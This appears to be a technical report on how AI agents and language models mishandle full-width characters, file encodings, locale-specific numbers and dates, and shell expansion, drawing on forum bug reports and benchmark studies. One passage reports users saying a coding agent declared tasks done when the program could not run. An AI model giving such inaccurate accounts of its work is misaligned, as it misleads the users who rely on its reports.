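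All 14 models had the same architecture, with about a billion parameters, and were trained on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Where two tokenizers shared a token, the researchers gave it the same starting values in both models. The amount of training text still differed, from about 100 gigabytes for one model to 471 for another, because a token holds more text in some tokenizers than in others. A further experiment with equal amounts of text suggested that this difference affected the models' general ability but not their robustness.

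The test consists of about 5,000 multiple-choice items built from simple questions, such as the capital of France. Native speakers translated 40 general questions into the other four languages and wrote altered versions with the same meaning. Some had missing accents or typing errors, and others used special Unicode characters, such as letters in circles. There were also small sets of questions on arithmetic and science. The researchers measured the relative loss of accuracy:

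relative drop = (accuracy on the original − accuracy on the altered version) / accuracy on the original

Unicode styling reduced accuracy the most, with an average relative drop of 0.53. A model that answered 80% of the original questions correctly would get about 38% of the styled ones right. Thirteen of the models lost between 0.51 and 0.61. The exception, which used the tokenizer of an older multilingual model called XGLM, lost only 0.11. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute this to the fact that XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC before splitting the text into tokens.

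| Change to the question | Average drop, 14 models | Drop with XGLM's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode styling, English | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Accents, other languages | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Foreign keyboard or romanized text, other languages | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mathematical formatting in LaTeX | 0.22 | 0.29 |

XGLM's tokenizer did worse than average on changes that NFKC does not undo, which supports their explanation. A single good score could have several causes, because real tokenizers differ in many ways at once. However, a model with this tokenizer can't faithfully read or write the styled characters, so an agent built on it could never supply a superscript 2 for an exact-match edit.

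Increasing model size helped little. Versions with the same tokenizer and 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22 across all kinds of change. Much larger commercial-scale models, trained for far longer, did only modestly better.

### The gap for full-width input

TokSuite comes closest to measuring how full-width text affects a model, but it doesn't test agents. Its models were not trained to follow instructions, and Altıntaş and colleagues left out programming tasks because models of this size performed too unevenly on them. TokSuite also tests whether a model chooses the right answer to a question, which is different from copying a string into a tool call. A model could understand a full-width number and still put it in a field that accepts only ordinary digits.

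Nobody seems to have published a test that gives an agent the same Japanese or Chinese request in full-width and ordinary characters and compares the tool calls. We therefore don't know how often agents convert full-width text, copy it unchanged, or receive text that the harness has already converted.

Whether an agent should convert full-width digits also depends on the field. If a user types １５００ as an amount, the agent should write 1500. But if a folder contains both "report2" and "report２" and the user asks the agent to delete "report２", converting the digit would delete the wrong file without raising an error. The straightened apostrophe in Cursor shows that models do make this kind of substitution in paths. A useful test would include both amounts and file names, because a model that always converted digits would get every amount right.

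### How text becomes unreadable

Reading text in the wrong encoding damages the characters, which in the earlier cases were intact but coded in an unexpected way. For example, UTF-8 stores é as two bytes. Windows-1252, an older encoding for Western European languages, uses one byte per character, so a program that reads those two bytes as Windows-1252 displays "Ã©".

English text hides an encoding mismatch because its letters have the same bytes in UTF-8, Windows-1252 and GBK. HaydenWelch (2025), a user of mapping software, spent a couple of hours looking for such a bug in a Python script, which used Windows-1252 because the programmer had not specified an encoding. The bug became visible only when a bullet point came back as three odd characters.

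Some of this damage is reversible. If a program writes Chinese text as GBK, the file looks like nonsense when opened as UTF-8, but reopening it as GBK restores the text. UTF-16, another encoding of Unicode, adds an empty byte to each English letter. This breaks even purely English program code, but converting the file to UTF-8 repairs it. When characters missing from an encoding are replaced with question marks, only a backup can restore the text, because every lost character becomes the same mark.

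### Cursor's file tools

The best-documented cases of an agent damaging file encodings come from Cursor users in 2026. In *Agent Write/StrReplace tools output GBK-encoded files on Chinese Windows*, a user of an April 7 build found that the agent had silently converted 12 files to GBK. The text looked correct in the chat window, and setting the editor, Python and Windows to UTF-8 made no difference.

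A second user traced the fault more closely in *Agent Write/StrReplace tools encode non-ASCII content as GBK*, using an April 28 build on a Mac connected to a Linux server, with every setting on UTF-8. The user asked the agent to write three Chinese characters, and the resulting file contained the six bytes of their GBK encoding instead of the nine bytes of UTF-8. A short Python script in the same shell wrote the correct nine bytes. When the agent inserted only English text into a file that already contained Chinese, the Chinese text stayed intact.

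The last comparison used the same tool and changed little besides the script of the new text. Together with the Python control, it places the fault in Cursor's own software, after the model has produced the text. The user listed both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 as affected, which is also consistent with a fault outside the model, so switching to a better model would not help.

Cursor's staff confirmed the bug in *Encoding errors on new files* and explained that the write tool sometimes detects the encoding of nearby files and converts new text to match, whatever the editor's settings. They also warned the user with the 12 damaged files of a "feedback loop". Presumably, each file the agent saves as GBK adds to the GBK files nearby, which makes the tool more likely to use GBK again.

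Other users lost text permanently. In *StrReplace Tool Corrupting UTF-8 Characters*, an edit replaced the Korean, Japanese and Chinese characters in a PHP file with question marks. Cursor's staff confirmed this as a known bug and said it also occurs on Linux. Another user counted 213 question marks in a Portuguese plan that the agent had saved, although the tool call contained the correct text.

The UTF-16 variant also affected English speakers. *Agent Write tool creates new files as BOM-less UTF-16LE on Windows* reports that new C# files created by a July 21 build would not compile, and staff confirmed that bug too. A July 30 build still damaged accented text, and the company had no date for a fix.

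Always writing UTF-8, as several users demanded, would solve only part of the problem. Cursor 2.4 ignored files' original encodings and saved everything as UTF-8, which damaged projects that relied on older Korean, Chinese or Western European encodings, as staff acknowledged in *Issue with Agent Corrupting Korean Characters (EUC-KR Encoding) during Auto-Edits*. In *Encoding errors on new files*, one user proposed the better rule of keeping an existing file's encoding and using UTF-8 for new files.

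Repairs can also cause damage. In *Spending tokens to repair UTF-16 that should have been UTF-8*, users complain that the agent reports a task as done when the program can't run, then spends further turns finding out why. One user asked for a single new file and later found that more than 3,000 files had been saved again, far more than the original fault had affected. Staff treated this as a separate problem and suggested that a repair script shared in the same thread might be scanning the whole project.

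The byte-level tests and the company's confirmations leave little doubt that the fault is real, but these reports don't show how often it damages files. People post on a fault forum when something has gone wrong, and Cursor has published no count of affected files.

### Similar reports about other agents

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describe related trouble on Windows. In *Incorrect Cyrillic rendering in Codex Agent on Windows*, one user saw Polish letters turn into question marks and blamed PowerShell 5.1, an older Windows shell that does not use UTF-8 by default. Forcing UTF-8 in the shell's settings fixed the problem for that user. Another report, *Codex on Windows*, links garbled text to failed edits. Codex edits a file by quoting some of the surrounding lines, and if it has read those lines garbled, the quotation doesn't match the file.

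OpenAI's Codex had at least one confirmed fault of this kind. The history of *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, includes a fix for Russian text that appeared garbled in command output. Codex had assumed that the output was UTF-8 and replaced any invalid bytes without trying to detect the encoding the command had used.

A user on Google's developer forum reports a different mechanism in *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*. After several edits to a long Japanese file, the tool began editing at the wrong positions and splitting characters between their bytes. The resulting text was not valid UTF-8, and some sessions crashed. An error of one or two bytes would remove a letter or two from an English file, but it can leave Japanese text that the software can't read.

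With Claude Code, the problem may start in the model's own output. *Claude Code Korean Text Corrupted?*, a guide from the software vendor Aident, discusses tool calls that contain the wrong Korean characters. It advises against Unicode escapes, which spell out a character's code point as a number. A wrong digit in that number produces a different but valid character, and changing the computer's language settings can't correct this, according to the guide. The guide is weaker evidence than the Cursor reports because it offers troubleshooting advice rather than a controlled test.

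### Invalid UTF-8 from the model

A model can also produce bytes that do not decode to text in any language. Many tokenizers build tokens from bytes rather than characters, so that 256 basic units can cover all of Unicode. A token may therefore hold only part of a character, and the tokenizer does not force the model to produce the rest.

Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, proved that this is unavoidable. Let V be the tokenizer's vocabulary, V\* the set of all sequences that its tokens can form, and Y\* the set of all valid UTF-8 texts. Then:

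if V ⊄ Y\*, then V\* ⊄ Y\*

A model can produce invalid UTF-8 if its vocabulary has even one token that is not valid UTF-8, because it can output that token alone. This applies to Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2, which all use tokenizers that work entirely on bytes. It also applies to the first three generations of Gemma and the early Mistral models, whose tokenizers mostly use whole characters but keep single-byte tokens for rare ones.

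Correct output can become garbled too. Most services send a model's answer piece by piece, and a piece may end in the middle of a character. If a and b are two such pieces, then:

decode(a + b) ≠ decode(a) + decode(b)

On the left, the software joins the bytes before decoding them and recovers the character. On the right, it decodes each half separately and gets replacement characters, the question marks in a black diamond that stand for unreadable bytes. Firestone and colleagues found this bug in several widely used programs for running models, including vLLM and SGLang. Software can avoid it by holding back an incomplete character until its remaining bytes arrive.

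The problem matters for tool calls because some harnesses use constrained generation, which blocks any token that would break a required format. SynCode, which does this, originally checked whole characters and could not handle a token containing only part of one. When Firestone and colleagues asked for a single emoji in response to each of 100 tweets, this version crashed every time. A version that checked bytes never crashed and produced the right emoji in 62% of cases.

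Users do see replacement characters in practice. In *Severe Code Encoding Issues When Using Cursor with Claude Models*, Cursor's staff said that some users in China had reported them since August 2024. In *Korean characters broken (encoding issue) in Composer/Agent*, staff advised people working in Korean in April 2026 to switch from Cursor's Composer 2 to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not have the fault. The difference between models doesn't show whether Composer 2 generated incomplete characters or the service split them on the way, because changing the model can also change the software that runs it. The proof doesn't settle this either, since it shows that invalid output is possible but not how often it occurs.

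Deleting the invalid bytes from such output joins the text on either side. Firestone and colleagues quote the Unicode standard's warning that the joined text can "take a new meaning", and they consider this especially relevant to programs that run code written by a model. If the software inserts a replacement character instead, a person reading the command can at least see that something is missing.

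## Number and date formats

Text can reach an agent with every character intact and still be ambiguous, like the bookkeeper's "1.500". Dates can be ambiguous too, because countries order the day, month and year differently.

### Conventions for numbers

Germans write the American 922,436.38 as 922.436,38, swapping the comma and the point. The French write it as 922 436,38, with a thin space between groups of digits, and Swiss texts often use an apostrophe there. Indians use the same marks as Americans but group the last three whole digits together and the rest in pairs, which gives 9,22,436.38. The pairs match the Indian units lakh (one hundred thousand) and crore (ten million).

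Many scripts, including Arabic, Bengali and Thai, also have their own digits, each with a separate code point. A Hindi text may have १७२९ where an English one has 1729. Most of these sets work like 0 to 9, so a program can convert them one digit at a time. Chinese numerals work differently because they include signs for ten, hundred and ten thousand.

Digits from most scripts are rare in the text used to train models. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, sampled four public collections of training text and found that 72.4% of the digits were 0 to 9. Perso-Arabic digits made up 12.2% and Devanagari digits, which are used in Hindi, made up 9.1%. No other script exceeded 1.4%.

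### An order for "123.456" screws

Suppose a German manufacturer's stock list gives next year's need for a certain screw as 123.456, and a buyer asks an agent to order that many. In German notation this is one hundred twenty-three thousand, four hundred fifty-six. An agent that applies English rules gets a little over 123, might well round it down because nobody sells part of a screw, and orders too few by a factor of a thousand:

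123,456 / 123.456 = 1,000

A string like "1.500" is dangerous because exactly three digits follow its only period, so it can mean 1.5 under English rules or 1500 under German rules. In 1.234.567 the second period rules out the English reading, and in 123.45 the two final digits rule out the German one, so a strict parser would reject either number under the wrong rules. A lenient parser might delete the mark it treats as a group separator. If that mark is actually a decimal mark followed by d digits, deleting it multiplies the value by 10 to the power d, so 123,45 becomes 12345, a hundred times too large.

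Knowing what a number measures can help a reader tell whether a point marks decimals or thousands. Most currencies have two decimal places, so a price of 123.456 should look odd to an English reader. Weights and laboratory values often have three, so a thousands separator misread as a decimal point looks normal.

### Conventions for dates

Most of Europe and Latin America write dates with the day first, the United States puts the month first, and China and Japan start with the year. Punctuation is only a weak clue to the order. Periods, as in 3.7.2023, suggest German or another European language, but the British and the Americans both use slashes.

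Some countries also count years differently. The Islamic Hijri calendar has twelve lunar months, and its year is about eleven days shorter than the Gregorian one. The Hijri year 1445 ran from July 2023 to July 2024. Thailand's official calendar is 543 years ahead of the Gregorian calendar, so 2026 is 2569 there. Japanese forms often count years from the start of the emperor's reign and may shorten 3 April 2026 to 8/4/3. Software can easily fail to detect a Thai year, because 2569 is also a valid Gregorian year.

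### A booking for 03/04/2026

In February 2026, a user in London asks an agent to book a hotel room for 03/04/2026, meaning Friday 3 April. An agent that reads the date the American way books Wednesday 4 March, 30 days too early. The hotel's website accepts the booking because 4 March is a real date with rooms available.

A month-first parser can misread a day-first date on 132 days of the year. Both numbers are 12 or lower on 144 dates (12 × 12), and 12 of those, such as 04/04, are the same in either order. Swapping the day and month moves each of the other 132 by 27 to 323 days. On the remaining 221 days of a non-leap year, the day is above 12, so the parser has to report an error or try the other order.

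A month-first parser that switches to day-first when the month is invalid is arguably worse than one that fails. It reads 13/04/2026 as 13 April but 12/04/2026 as 4 December, so it gets only some British dates right. A developer who tests it with 25/12/2026 won't notice the problem. Including the weekday in the London request would resolve the ambiguity, since 4 March 2026 is not a Friday, but only if the agent checks it.

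### Misreading, miscalculating and miswriting

A wrong number in a tool call can come from three different errors. Suppose an agent has to pay the total of two German invoices, for 922.436,38 and 4.359 euros. In English notation, the correct total is 926,795.38 euros.

| Error | Example | Amount the tool uses |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the input | The model takes 4.359 for four and a fraction, then adds correctly | 922,440.739 |
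| Miscalculating | The model reads both amounts correctly but slips in the addition | 926,895.38 |
| Writing a value that the tool parses differently | The model writes "926.795,38", and the tool deletes the comma | 926.79538 |

A calculator would prevent only the miscalculation. If it were given the misread 4.359, its total would still be wrong. A tester can find out which error occurred by having the model restate each amount in plain digits before adding them, then comparing the restated amounts, the total and the value in the tool call. Most of the published experiments record only a final answer, so their scores mix at least two of these errors.

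### Arithmetic in twenty other scripts

Reddy and colleagues tested how well models calculate with unfamiliar digits and separators. They generated 500 problems, 125 each for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They dropped 109 with numbers so large that every model failed and another 55 whose numbers did not fit the planned formats consistently, leaving 336 problems with numbers of one to eight digits. They rewrote each problem in 20 other numeral scripts and, separately, in six combinations of decimal mark and grouping.

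The study covered nine models. The five small ones all did very badly at arithmetic in the other scripts, so the main results concern Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. These four were generally good at copying numbers from another script into the digits 0 to 9. Claude got 92% right, GPT-4o and Gemini 89%, and Llama 77%. Some of the errors came from very rare scripts. Claude correctly transcribed only 7% of the numbers in Osmanya, a script for Somali that several models mistook for Osage, the script of a Native American language.

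The models did far worse at arithmetic than at transcription. When the instructions stayed in English and only the digits changed, accuracy fell by about 66 to 87% on average, depending on the model. This is surprising because the models could read most of the digits. Part of the reason may be that the answer had to be in the same script as the question. A model that read and added Devanagari numbers correctly but answered in ordinary digits would fail. The transcription test only involved converting other digits into 0 to 9, so it doesn't show whether the models could write those other digits.

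An agent rarely has to do this, because a tool's amount field normally takes the digits 0 to 9. The drop of 66 to 87% therefore probably overstates the risk for an agent that receives an order in Hindi. It still shows that being able to read a number does not guarantee working with it correctly.

Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference. Translating the word for the operation, such as "plus", into a language that uses the script helped substantially. The best results came from a prompt in that language with a table matching each of the script's digits to its equivalent from 0 to 9.

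The regression by Reddy and colleagues suggests a more modest effect than their claim that such prompts can "greatly narrow" the gap. The prompt with the table multiplies the odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by about 1.8 (e^0.581), while Devanagari digits multiply them by about 0.14 (e^−1.995). Together they leave the odds at about a quarter of those for ordinary digits with an English prompt. The regression leaves out Gemini and the five hardest scripts, and it assumes that the prompt helps equally with all the others.

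### When the point and comma swap roles

The tests of separators used only the digits 0 to 9. When the researchers accepted answers in any format, three of the four models handled formatted numbers nearly as well as plain ones, but Gemini did not. When answers had to match the question's format, the models did best with the American format and worst with the format that swaps the point and comma.

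The regression puts a figure on this. If p is the probability of a correct answer, each format adds a coefficient to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + coefficient of the format + other effects

The coefficient of the swapped format is −2.259. Since e^−2.259 ≈ 0.104, swapping the marks cuts the odds of a correct answer to about a tenth. For a model that gets 95% of problems right in the American format, this works out as follows:

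- odds in the American format: 0.95 / 0.05 = 19
- odds in the swapped format: 19 × 0.104 ≈ 1.98
- accuracy in the swapped format: 1.98 / (1 + 1.98) ≈ 66%

The same calculation for the other formats gives smaller losses:

| Format | Share of formatted numbers in training text | Coefficient | 95% accuracy becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 63.3% | 0 | 95% |
| 922 436.38 | 8.3% | −0.991 | 88% |
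| 922'436,38 | 2.1% | −1.278 | 84% |
| 9,22,436.38 | 9.5% | −1.342 | 83% |
| 922 436,38 | 10.2% | −1.460 | 82% |
| 922.436,38 | 6.6% | −2.259 | 66% |

Rarity alone doesn't explain the order, because the apostrophe format is the rarest in the training text but hurts performance much less than the swapped format. Reddy and colleagues point out that groups of digits separated by periods often occur in internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic. A simpler explanation is that both marks in the swapped format are familiar and have the opposite meaning in the most common format, while an apostrophe between digits is unlikely to be mistaken for a decimal mark.

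Some of the loss may also come from problems that are ambiguous. The instructions were in English, so a competent reader would take 4.359 to mean a little over four. The reader could tell that the period separates thousands only from another number in the problem, such as 922.436,38. The 55 problems that the researchers removed may have included the most ambiguous ones.

Two worked examples in the prompt improved performance by 20 to 60%. A hint naming the decimal mark and the group separator also helped, although Reddy and colleagues call its effect negligible. Their coefficients compare each prompt with an easier task that accepted any answer format. Requiring the same format has a coefficient of −0.793 without the hint and −0.075 with it, so the hint removes most of the penalty and roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer (e^0.718 ≈ 2.05). Adding the hint would be an easy way to improve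 an agent's performance if somebody knew which convention the text follows, but with the German stock list the agent has to work that out itself.

### Limits of the arithmetic tests

To isolate the effect of the notation, Reddy and colleagues prompted the models to respond with only the answer, so the models could not work step by step or use a calculator. An agent can usually do both, which should prevent many of the miscalculations.

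Misreadings would remain, and the study can't show how common they are. It sorts errors into failures to follow instructions, wrong formatting, missing answers and arithmetic errors, but "arithmetic error" covers any wrong result. A model that reads 4.359 as four and a fraction and then adds correctly is counted with one that forgets to carry a digit. Most of Claude's and GPT-4o's failures in the swapped format were classed as arithmetic errors.

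Exact-match scoring also makes the results harder to interpret, because where the prompt required a particular format, a correct value in the wrong format counted as a failure. This seems to have lowered Gemini's scores in particular, since worked examples almost eliminated its formatting errors. The researchers suspect that its tokenizer, which splits numbers into single digits, also contributed. But Qwen3 4B's tokenizer does the same, and that model did best among the small ones. At its peak, it did about as well as the large models.

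Stronger models have since replaced all four of the large ones, so the effect sizes are out of date. The order of difficulty may well still hold, because the swapped marks are ambiguous however good the model is.

### Translating values between English and German

Agents often have to move a value between texts that follow different conventions. Kaye tested this with five models of at most roughly eight billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer. The 700 samples came from the European Parliament, the European Medicines Agency and news commentary, and each contained a time, a date or a number. The models translated in both directions. Each value earned one point for being correct and another for being in the right local format.

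Kaye used a plain request to translate as the baseline and compared it with three strategies: listing the formatting rules in the prompt, asking the model to work step by step, and correcting the values after translation with a date-parsing library.

| Strategy | Locale not named | Locale named |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Rules in the prompt | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Step by step | 40.2% | 40.3% |
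| Correction afterward | 26.9% | 28.4% |

Only the rules improved on the baseline, by three to four points. Kaye reports a statistically significant improvement whether or not the prompt named the locale, but by the study's own threshold of 0.0083, the difference from the baseline is significant only when the prompt named it (p = 0.0040, against 0.0106 without the locale). Later correction scored low partly because two of the models kept repeating the example from the prompt instead of extracting the values from the sentence.

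The averages combine models with very different scores. On a plain request, Qwen3 4B scored 92.2% on numbers from English to German and 87.9% in the other direction. SalamandraTA 2B, a model built for translation, scored 22.0% and 36.5%. Dates were harder, at least into English, where even Qwen3 4B scored only 64.1%.

A correct number in the wrong format earns half the points, and a correct date spelled out in words earns none, so a score of 50% does not mean that half the values were wrong. For an agent, the value matters most, but a combined score doesn't show how often the value was correct. Some mistakes did not involve separators. Models turned "14 Uhr" (2:00 pm) into 2:30 pm, which would make someone half an hour late for a meeting.

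Naming the locale, for example as British English, raised the score in 66 of 120 comparisons and lowered it in 52. Reddy and colleagues found that naming a script had no effect, while matching its digits to 0–9 helped. In both studies, the models gained more from an explicit rule than from the name of a convention they presumably already knew.

### Dates in fragments

Tokenizers cut dates in awkward places. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 10271606, a compact way of writing 27 October 1606, into 102, 716 and 06, so no token matches the day or the year. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, built a benchmark called DateAugBench to measure the consequences. It has 6,500 examples in 21 date formats:

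- 3,000 questions about a fact on a certain date, such as which team a footballer played for;
- 1,500 questions asking whether two differently written dates are the same;
- 2,000 calculations, such as finding the date 10,000 days before another.

The ten models in the main comparison recognized equivalent dates in 88 to 97% of cases, on yes-or-no questions where guessing would give about 50%. Their accuracy was 24 to 65% on the calculations and 9 to 53% on the questions about facts. The questions about facts also test knowledge, so the low scores on them don't show that the models misread the dates.

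A comparison of formats on the questions about facts says more about reading. GPT-4o answered 71.2% correctly when the date had slashes, as in DD/MM/YYYY, and 61.2% when the same digits ran together. Llama 3 fell from 50.9% to 38.5%. Bhatia and colleagues relate such differences to a "date fragmentation ratio":

F = 0.10 S + 0.10 D + 0.05 (N − N₀) + 0.30 θ

S is 1 if the tokenizer splits the day, month or year, and D is 1 if it loses the separators. N is the number of tokens, N₀ is the number in a clean split, and θ measures how much the tokens differ from those in the clean split. Across formats and models, accuracy tended to be lower when F was higher (correlation −0.42).

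That is moderate evidence at best. The models differ in size and training as well as tokenizer, a problem the TokSuite experiment avoided. Removing the separators also makes a date harder for people to read, so the difficulty may not come from tokenization. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously evaluate the ratio.

The layer at which a Qwen2.5 model can tell that two dates are the same depends on the model's size and on the dates. For dates before 2010, the 7B version needed only 4 layers and the 0.5B version 12, which suggests that larger models reassemble the fragments of a date in earlier layers. This pattern does not hold for dates from 2010 to 2025, which are closer to the dates that agents mostly handle. For these, the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions needed 16, 21 and 17 layers, and the 0.5B version could not match the dates at any layer.

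### Tokens or a sense of time

The follow-up, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026), extended the question to English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. The researchers translated 750 English questions into the other four languages and wrote each version in four date formats, for a total of 15,000 questions. The formats included Hijri dates in Arabic and Hausa and lunar dates in Chinese. The questions covered date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events.

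They compared two explanations for a model's errors: fragmentation, as before, and how neatly the model represents time internally. To measure the second, they fitted a linear formula that recovers the year from the model's activations. A good fit (a high R²) means that the years lie roughly in order along a line, which might make it easier to add or subtract them.

Fragmentation was associated with errors in languages with less training text. On date arithmetic, its correlation with accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. The fit of the formula correlated with accuracy in English (0.77) and Chinese (0.75), but barely in Hausa (0.10). A regression over 285,000 answers supported this difference between languages. If this is right, a better tokenizer would help Hausa users much more than English users.

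The evidence is still correlational, and two languages are weak evidence for a claim about all languages with little training text. Some scores are also odd. GPT-4o got 71.3% in Arabic but 54.3% in English, the language of the original questions, and Qwen3 14B scored much lower overall than the 4B version. These differences suggest that something besides date handling, perhaps the form of the answers, affected the results.

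For Hijri dates in Hausa, the paper's table of formats shows an Islamic month with a Hijri year, but its appendix describes combining Islamic month names with the Gregorian year. Such a date would belong to neither calendar. The overall accuracies combine all four formats, so they don't show how much harder a Hijri date is than a Gregorian one.

### Models against parsing libraries

*PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) comes closer to separating misreading from miscalculating because it tests date reading and date arithmetic separately. One task is to convert an untidy date such as "Feb/Sun 26th,7111 ,1 AM 45" into a standard year-first form. Another is to add 250 days to a date already in that form. A third combines both skills by asking whether someone who needs 250 days to prepare for an event will be ready in time.

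Six widely used parsing libraries did far worse than GPT-5 at converting these messy dates. The best, Python's dateparser, got 36% right, and the JavaScript library chrono-node got none. GPT-5 got between 89% and 98% right, depending on the wording of the prompt.

The comparison is less favorable to models than it looks. The libraries ran with default settings and no hint about the format, on strings that few people would type. The libraries may also fail more safely. Python's dateutil in its default mode raises an error if it can't interpret part of a string, so the harness can respond. The models almost always produced a well-formed date, so their mistakes would pass a format check.

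Calculation was also unreliable. When adding 250 days to a date, GPT-5 scored 88 to 97% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71 to 100%, again depending on the prompt. Wrong answers were typically off by more than 100 days, too much to be one-day slips at the end of a month. Scores on the separate skills did not predict scores on the planning questions, which combined them. GPT-5 got only 60 to 86% of these right, where guessing would give 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got at least 98%.

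After training on 50,000 examples, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters reached 100% on date conversion and, in a separate run, on adding 250 days to a date. The training and test dates came from the same generator, so the result may not extend to dates that people write in other ways.

PRIMETIME does not test cases like the London booking. Gaere and von Wangenheim wrote every month as a word or abbreviation and excluded ambiguous dates such as 03/04/2024 so that each question would have a single correct answer. This keeps scoring simple, but it removes the dates most likely to mislead an agent without triggering an error.

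### Two accepted answers, one booking

DateAugBench includes ambiguous dates and accepts every valid reading of them. When the question asks for the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, the grading model is instructed to accept either reference answer: 18 November 1997, which treats 5/4/2025 as 5 April, or 17 December 1997, which treats it as 4 May.

Accepting either date is fair when grading a chatbot, because the question contains no clue to the writer's country and both readings are reasonable. The person asking can also see the answer and say they meant the other date.

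If a London user writes 03/04, an agent filling in a booking form should enter 3 April. Under DateAugBench's rule, 4 March would also count as correct. A model that always read the month first, or chose the order at random, could therefore get full marks. A high score doesn't show that an agent will pick the date its user meant.

The other studies also do not measure how often a model chooses the wrong order when the context makes the right one clear. The 2026 follow-up uses the same grading rule, and Kaye's scoring accepts both the British and the American order in English dates.

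A test for agents would supply that context, such as a British address or an earlier message that mentions 25/03/2026, and accept only the matching date. If there is no context, the agent should ask. The test could adapt the answer format of *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark for clock times. When the clocks go back in autumn, one hour occurs twice, and a model asked about a time in that hour must give both moments. When a time doesn't exist because the clocks have gone forward, the model must abstain. In the same format, a model given 03/04/2026 would get credit for answering both 3 April and 4 March. An agent has to notice both readings before it can ask which one is meant.

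### Correct values that the software misreads

Even an agent that understands a date can pass it on in a form that the next program reads differently. *QueryGraph* (2026), a system that plans queries across several tools, includes a prompt that tells a model to rewrite every full date as MM/DD/YYYY. Its example turns "February 2, 2026" into 02/02/2026, which looks the same whether the month or the day comes first. The prompt has no rule for numeric dates already written day first.

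A British date such as 03/04/2026 (3 April) already looks like the required month-first format, so the model may leave it unchanged, and every later tool will then read it as 4 March. If the model understands the date and correctly writes 04/03/2026, a tool with British settings will still read it as 4 March. The hotel receives the same wrong booking in both cases, although the date was misread before conversion only in the first.

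The best-documented cases involving numbers come from the programs that score models. In their Greek experiments, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a faulty scorer that deletes commas before it reads a number, so a Greek 3,5 (three and a half) becomes 35. They consider this worse than rejecting a correct answer, because it can also accept a wrong one. The fault affected only 5 of 1,100 answers in their mathematics test, but it would never have shown up in English tests.

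*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a similar weakness in Kaggle's scoring code for a multilingual mathematics benchmark. The code treats every period as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German 1.000, meaning one thousand, would become 1. The researchers replaced this with a rule that drops two zeros after a comma or period, assuming they are the cents in a price. They warn that other tasks would need a different rule.

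Such a fault can also change how a model writes if the scorer is used in training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the fault while checking whether the scorer could provide the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well. A model trained with that scorer would lose points for correct Greek notation and could learn to write numbers in the English style, even for Greek readers and software with Greek settings.

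## Shell conventions and locale settings

Regional settings can change the result of a shell command, just as they can change the amount of a payment. The shell also rewrites parts of a command before running it, which adds another difficulty.

### What a shell does to a command

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder named "old files". Bash, the usual shell on Linux, first splits the command into words at unquoted spaces. It then replaces tildes and variables with their values, splits the value of any unquoted variable at its spaces, and replaces wildcards with the names of matching files. After these steps, it starts the delete program and passes it the resulting list of names. If the agent forgot the quotation marks, the list contains "old" and "files" as separate targets, and the program deletes whatever has those names.

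GNU's *3.5.2 Tilde Expansion*, a page of the Bash manual, sets out the rules for the tilde. In an ordinary command, a tilde has a special meaning only at the start of a word and outside quotation marks. Alone or before a slash, it stands for the value of HOME, a variable that normally holds the path of the user's home directory. Followed by a login name, as in "~fred", it stands for that user's home directory. Adding a space before a tilde at the end of a folder's name therefore changes the tilde from part of the name to a reference to the home directory.

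In Bash, single quotes make everything inside them literal. Inside double quotes, Bash still fills in variables but doesn't expand tildes or wildcards. An agent that quotes a whole path to protect a space may therefore also stop the tilde from expanding, and the command will look for a folder named `~`.

Programs that open files without a shell often don't expand the tilde. In *Feature Request(antigravity-cli & antigravity 2)*, a user of Google's coding agent warns that a permission rule with an unexpanded tilde "silently becomes a no-op". The user's example is a rule that grants access, but the same fault would be worse in a rule that blocks access, because the user would believe the folder was protected.

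Mixing the two behaviors can be destructive. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, which promotes the company's sandboxes, describes a November 2025 bug report in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When the agent later tried to remove the folder, it didn't put the tilde in quotation marks, so the shell replaced it with the path of the home directory.

### Wildcards

Wildcard patterns, or globs, vary from tool to tool. Lim, Adkins and Marron (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Glob Ecosystem*, collected 62,713 of them from 1,966 software projects and compared Bash, Python, Node.js, Ruby, PHP and Go. All six support the asterisk, which appears in 91% of the patterns. They differ on the double asterisk, which searches subfolders at every depth. Python and Bash need an option to turn it on, and Go's standard library lacks it.

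When the `globstar` option is off, Bash treats a double asterisk as a single one. An agent that searches a project for leaked passwords could then miss the deeper folders and report that it found none, with no error to show that the search was incomplete.

Lim and colleagues also classified 2,160 bug reports, questions and vulnerability records about globs. They put 24.5% under security, 23.5% under missing features and 18.1% under reliability, and they call security a dominant concern. However, 444 of the records came from a database of security vulnerabilities. If all of those were classified as security problems, only 86 of the other 1,716 records were, or about 5%. The counts show what kinds of problem occur, but not how common each is in everyday use.

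### PowerShell and the Windows command prompt

Windows has two common shells of its own, PowerShell and the older command prompt, and their rules differ from Bash's and from each other's.

| Text in the command | Bash | PowerShell on Windows | Command prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde | home directory | home directory for built-in commands; for other programs only in recent versions | ordinary character |
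| Single quotes | make text literal | make text literal; curly ones work too | ordinary characters |
| Backslash | makes the next character literal | separates folders | separates folders |
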